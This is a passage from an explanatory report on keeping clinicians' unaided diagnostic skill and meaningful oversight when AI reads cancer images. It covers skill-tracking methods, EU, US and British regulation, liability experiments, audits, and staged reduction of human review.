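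AI could also give trainees experience that their hospital can't. The Munich retrieval system could show a trainee dozens of confirmed salivary gland tumours in an afternoon, letting them try to diagnose each one before seeing the answer. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* suggests generating realistic images of rare diseases and assigning trainees cases they have not yet seen. Real slides with confirmed diagnoses would be safer, because a generator trained on ten examples of a tumour may reproduce their peculiarities, and trainees might learn those instead of the features of the disease.

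AI could also change how many cases the experts at reference centres see. They will see fewer if community hospitals begin to accept the software's answer instead of sending slides for a second opinion, but more if it prompts hospitals to refer tumours they would have misclassified. Developers test new models against these experts' diagnoses, so if the experts lost skill from seeing fewer cases, the software's errors would be harder to detect.

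### How to measure unaided skill

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. The hospital needs to take the first measurement before the software arrives, or it will have nothing to compare later results with.

In colonoscopy, a hospital can track unaided skill with a cumulative sum, the method used in the Japanese study. In a simple version, the total after examination *n* is

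*S*ₙ = *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − *p*

where *x*ₙ is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the doctor's detection rate before AI. If *p* is 0.28, each examination with an adenoma adds 0.72 and each one without subtracts 0.28. The total stays near zero if the doctor's skill is unchanged, and loses about six points per 100 examinations if the detection rate falls to 22%. But chance alone can move it by up to about nine points in 100 examinations. Reliably detecting a fall of that size would take around 400 unaided examinations, so a hospital might have to combine results from several doctors.

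Screening mammography has too few cancers for this approach. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see only about three cancers in a month without AI. An annual test on stored mammograms with known outcomes would be more practical. It should include cancers that the AI missed. Readers may be more alert in a test than in the clinic, but a fall in their scores from one year to the next would still be a warning if each year's cases were new and equally difficult.

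If clinicians recorded an opinion before opening the AI's output, hospitals could measure their skill on every case. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends this for trainees, along with a one-line note of every disagreement with the AI. But clinicians may perform differently when they know an AI result is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. Hospitals would therefore still need some sessions in which clinicians know they won't see an AI result.

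Britain's EDITH trial could test whether readers keep their skill in routine screening, because each clinic works without AI on randomly chosen days. Researchers could compare detection on those days with the same readers' results from before the trial, and preferably also with results from services that have not adopted AI. Without that second comparison, any change could have the same alternative explanations as in Poland.

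For rare tumours, a reference centre could send the same set of unlabelled digital slides to many hospitals each year. A set of twenty would be too small to assess one pathologist reliably, but the combined results could show whether skill was declining nationally. The scoring should also give credit for referring an unfamiliar tumour to a specialist.

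## What law, liability and hospitals ask of the reviewer

A hospital that regularly tested its clinicians' unaided skill would be doing more than the law requires. The rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain mostly concern who reviews the AI's output and what powers that person has, and none sets a minimum catch rate.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats diagnostic AI as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Developers can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the hospital to put in place.

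The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness alone is unlikely to reduce this bias much. The doctors in Lahore had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still accepted many wrong answers, and a video about AI's weaknesses made no measurable difference to radiologists reading mammograms.

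Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to review each case. A screening service that let AI clear low-risk mammograms could arguably comply if staff monitored the software and could stop it. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

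These duties do not apply to cancer software yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*), and it covers medical devices (Morgan Lewis, *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments*, 2026).

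The duties may be in a different law by then. According to MedTech Europe, the industry's association, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into the EU's medical device rules during the negotiations, but governments preferred to keep both sets of requirements and prevailed. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) had argued against the move, warning that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose most of its obligations.

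The Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to remove requirements that overlap between the two laws and to have the Commission write rules specifically for AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. It also wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament is due to vote in mid-December, and negotiations with governments would follow.

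### American rules on software that assists or decides

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. But the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The American College of Radiology notes that the FDA kept this position when it revised its guidance in January 2026. AI that reads cancer images is therefore still regulated as a device, even if a clinician can easily check its output.

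The FDA classifies these devices by their intended role. One category covers software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and other images. Under its legal definition, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *§ 892.2070 Medical image analyzer*, such a device "is not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". Product labels contain similar wording. The label for MammoScreen 4, a mammography AI, warns against basing decisions about patients solely on its analysis, according to a summary published by Innolitics. These restrictions limit the uses for which a manufacturer can sell the software, but they do not control how carefully a radiologist looks at the images.

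The rules for mammography also cover the reader. The eCFR's *§ 900.12 Quality standards* requires physicians who interpret mammograms to have a licence and specialist training, and to read at least 960 examinations every two years. That is a low minimum for someone who has to catch an AI's errors. At the cancer rate in the UCLA study, 480 examinations a year would include about three cancers. If the AI missed a quarter of them, as it did in that study at the higher threshold, the physician would see fewer than one cancer a year that the AI had missed.

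The same regulation requires clinics to follow up positive mammograms and compare pathology results with each physician's assessments. This requirement comes closer to measuring performance than anything in Article 14, but it does not make clinics separate the AI's errors from the physician's or count how many of the AI's errors the physician corrected.

In April 2026 the FDA refused to accept human review as a substitute for its own review of radiology AI. Harrison.ai had petitioned to exempt several types of this software from premarket review under certain conditions, arguing that radiologists readily notice changes that affect safety, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. As Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that the true diagnosis may not be known until the software has already contributed to a misdiagnosis.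 It added that in screening, a physician cannot definitively tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy.

The London arbitrators dismissed about three-quarters of the AI's false alarms without a biopsy. But they also dismissed a similar share of its correct flags on cancers that surfaced later, which supports the FDA's argument.

### The British position

Britain has no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act and regulates diagnostic AI as a medical device. The clearest requirement for human readers in cancer imaging is double reading in England's breast screening programme. The EDITH trial is testing exceptions to that requirement. The government has promised to keep clinicians "firmly in control" but has set no measure of whether hospitals do so.

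| | A person reads each case | A person can intervene | Evidence that reviewers correct the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from August 2028 for devices) | Not required | Required | Not required |
| US rules for mammography | Required | Implied | Not required |
| English breast screening | Required, with two readers | Implied | Not required |

### What mock jurors blame radiologists for

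Fear of a lawsuit can push a clinician either to follow the AI or to overrule it. A radiologist who accepts a wrong output will struggle to blame the software if its label included a caution against relying on it alone. But if the radiologist overrules a correct warning from the AI, there will be a record of that warning.

Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment on keeping the AI's results on file, has also studied how jurors might see the second situation. For the study, more than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The figures below come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a summary by AZmed, which sells radiology AI.

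| Share of participants who held the radiologist liable | AI had also missed it | AI had flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing the flagged brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. In screening, usually far more than half of the flags are false, and in one of the mammography studies 97% were false among women with non-dense breasts. A jury that heard such a figure might blame the radiologist less, though the patient's lawyer would presumably point out that the flag in this case was correct.

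Both cases involved a missed abnormality, not harm from a needless biopsy after a false alarm. On this evidence, liability gives radiologists a reason to accept the AI's flags, and they risk less blame for a miss if the AI missed it too. This would probably increase recalls in a screening service, because arbitrators who feared being sued for dismissing a cancer would overrule fewer false alarms.

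In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants considered another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient was given a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it.

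The second look had not helped the patient, but participants seem to have treated it as a sign of diligence, so a hospital could reduce its legal risk by adopting a procedure that corrects no errors. When veterinary radiologists recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's output, they corrected slightly more of its errors but also overruled more of its correct outputs.

These were individuals reading short summaries, without lawyers, expert witnesses or a jury's discussion. Bernstein also said in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) that people's views of AI, and how those views affect liability, are changing quickly. The law is also unsettled. Gitau points out that the AI Act does not specify how to divide responsibility between the clinician who accepted a wrong output, the company that developed the software and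 the hospital that installed it.

### How the public judges a hospital after an injury

Hospitals also have to consider how patients would react if care involving AI injured them. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two experiments, published in 2026, in which researchers asked members of the public about a hospital whose care had injured a patient. In the first, participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to consider legal action, when AI was involved than when only a physician was.

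The second varied how the physician worked with the AI. The physician had only a limited oversight role, reviewed or built on an output the AI had already produced, or combined the AI's findings with an independent assessment. People blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less inclined to complain, when the physician had made an independent assessment.

That preference makes sense for cancer imaging, because a physician who starts from the AI's marks may never look for what it missed. But the patient was harmed in every version of the story, so participants were crediting effort rather than results. In the PulmoFoundation trial, pathologists who trusted their own judgement over the AI's were usually wrong. The public might still blame a hospital less if its reviewers overrode the AI in this way than if they accepted more of its answers and made fewer mistakes.

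The business school suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. But a hospital could do that by rewriting its patient leaflets, without changing how anyone reads a scan.

### Should a person read every case?

Many radiologists think AI should not read scans alone. Supriya Kulkarni, president of the Canadian Society of Breast Imaging, insists that AI must always work alongside a human reader, according to Head Topics' *Radiology Experts Confirm AI Cannot Replace Doctors in Medical Imaging*. The American College of Radiology and the RSNA had earlier urged the FDA not to create a pathway for autonomous AI, including software that only identifies normal examinations. They were concerned that there was no good way to ensure that such software would work at different hospitals, according to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous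 AI*. This concern was reasonable, because when Google's system was tested in London, it flagged two to three times as many women as the human readers did at newly connected sites.

The best argument for having a person read every case is that they can notice things the software was not designed to find, such as a symptom the patient has reported or a badly positioned image. The patient can also hold that person to account. A cancer researcher interviewed in Prospect's *The AI will see you now* (2026) called accountability the major issue and expected AI to remain a tool for doctors in the short and medium term.

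Reading every case takes less time than it might seem, because readers handle most normal mammograms quickly. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged normal, and found one cancer for about every 7,700 women in that group. At that speed, one reader would spend about 34 hours per cancer found, and two readers would spend 69 hours between them. Many people would consider that worthwhile. A stronger objection to reading every case is that 94 healthy women were recalled for each of those cancers.

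Screening services where two people read each mammogram can instead let AI replace one of them. A person still examines every woman's images, and radiologists spend much less time reading. This option has the best evidence. In the randomised MASAI trial, AI with one human reader for most women detected more cancers than double reading, with no increase in interval cancers. Britain is now testing this approach in the EDITH trial. In the United States, however, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so replacing a reader with AI would usually leave no human reader.

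When New York hospital executives met in March 2026, the head of the country's largest public hospital system said he was ready to let AI read scans first. The executives' proposal would require a rule change, because American mammography standards are written on the assumption that a physician interprets every examination.

The case for letting AI clear low-risk women is stronger than that panel suggested. In the Spanish AITIC trial, this approach found more cancers than standard double reading and cut human readings by nearly two-thirds. People are also bad at finding very rare targets, and a radiologist with fewer normal images to read could spend longer on the suspicious ones. Where radiologists are scarce, using AI this way might also spare women a wait of weeks for a result.

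Mohammed Suhail, the San Diego radiologist who objected, predicted that patients would die. The number depends on how many cancers a radiologist would have found among the women the AI cleared. Judging by the Spanish figures, two readers would find about one cancer per 1,800 of these women, and a single reader would presumably find fewer. American hospitals would need their own estimate, with several years of follow-up, before they could tell whether the time saved was worth missing those cancers.

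None of these savings is available when a pathologist has to name a rare tumour.

### Random audits and outcome monitoring

A service that stopped reading the examinations that AI cleared could still have people check a random sample of them, but this would find few missed cancers. At one cancer per 1,800 cleared examinations, reading 2,000 would find about one. To have a good chance of noticing that the rate had doubled, the service would need to read about 18,000, enough to find ten cancers at the original rate and 20 at the doubled rate. It could find more by checking more of the cases that scored just below the threshold, where missed cancers are probably more common.

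Hospital staff can detect a sudden change in the share of women the AI flags within weeks, without knowing who has cancer. Such a change suggests a problem with the software or a new machine. In London, two weeks of data were enough to detect one. But the AI can become worse at picking out the right women while the share flagged stays the same, so services also need to link its outputs to cancer registries. Linking them captures cancers that both the AI and human readers missed, which even repeated rereading may not reveal, but the results take years.

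Gitau recommends recording a clinician's explicit confirmation before an AI result enters the medical record, making it easy to disagree with the result, and auditing patterns of error so that developers can correct them. Requiring confirmation would do little by itself, since it takes one click. The audit would be more useful if it also recorded what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer.

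### Oversight that loosens in stages

Another option is to start with full human review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. For example, if an AI could prescribe acne creams, a physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

If the physician found no mistakes in the first 500 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne. This estimate assumes that the physician would notice a mistake. A reviewer who tends to agree with the AI will approve some of its errors, and the programme will count them as successes and loosen its oversight too early. The first stage therefore needs independent opinions, or outcomes that do not depend on the reviewer.

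Cancer screening would need much longer stages. Five hundred women would include about three cancers, and an AI that found all three could still miss up to 63% of cancers in general. A service should therefore set its stages by the number of cancers rather than women. Testing the software on 300 cancers would require screening about 50,000 women. The service should also return to an earlier stage after a major software update or a change of machine, since the earlier results might no longer apply.

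A hospital that sees two or three thymic tumours a year would take more than 30 years to reach 100. A country of 60 million people could reach that number in less than a year if every hospital sent its cases to a shared register and a reference centre confirmed each diagnosis without seeing the AI's answer.
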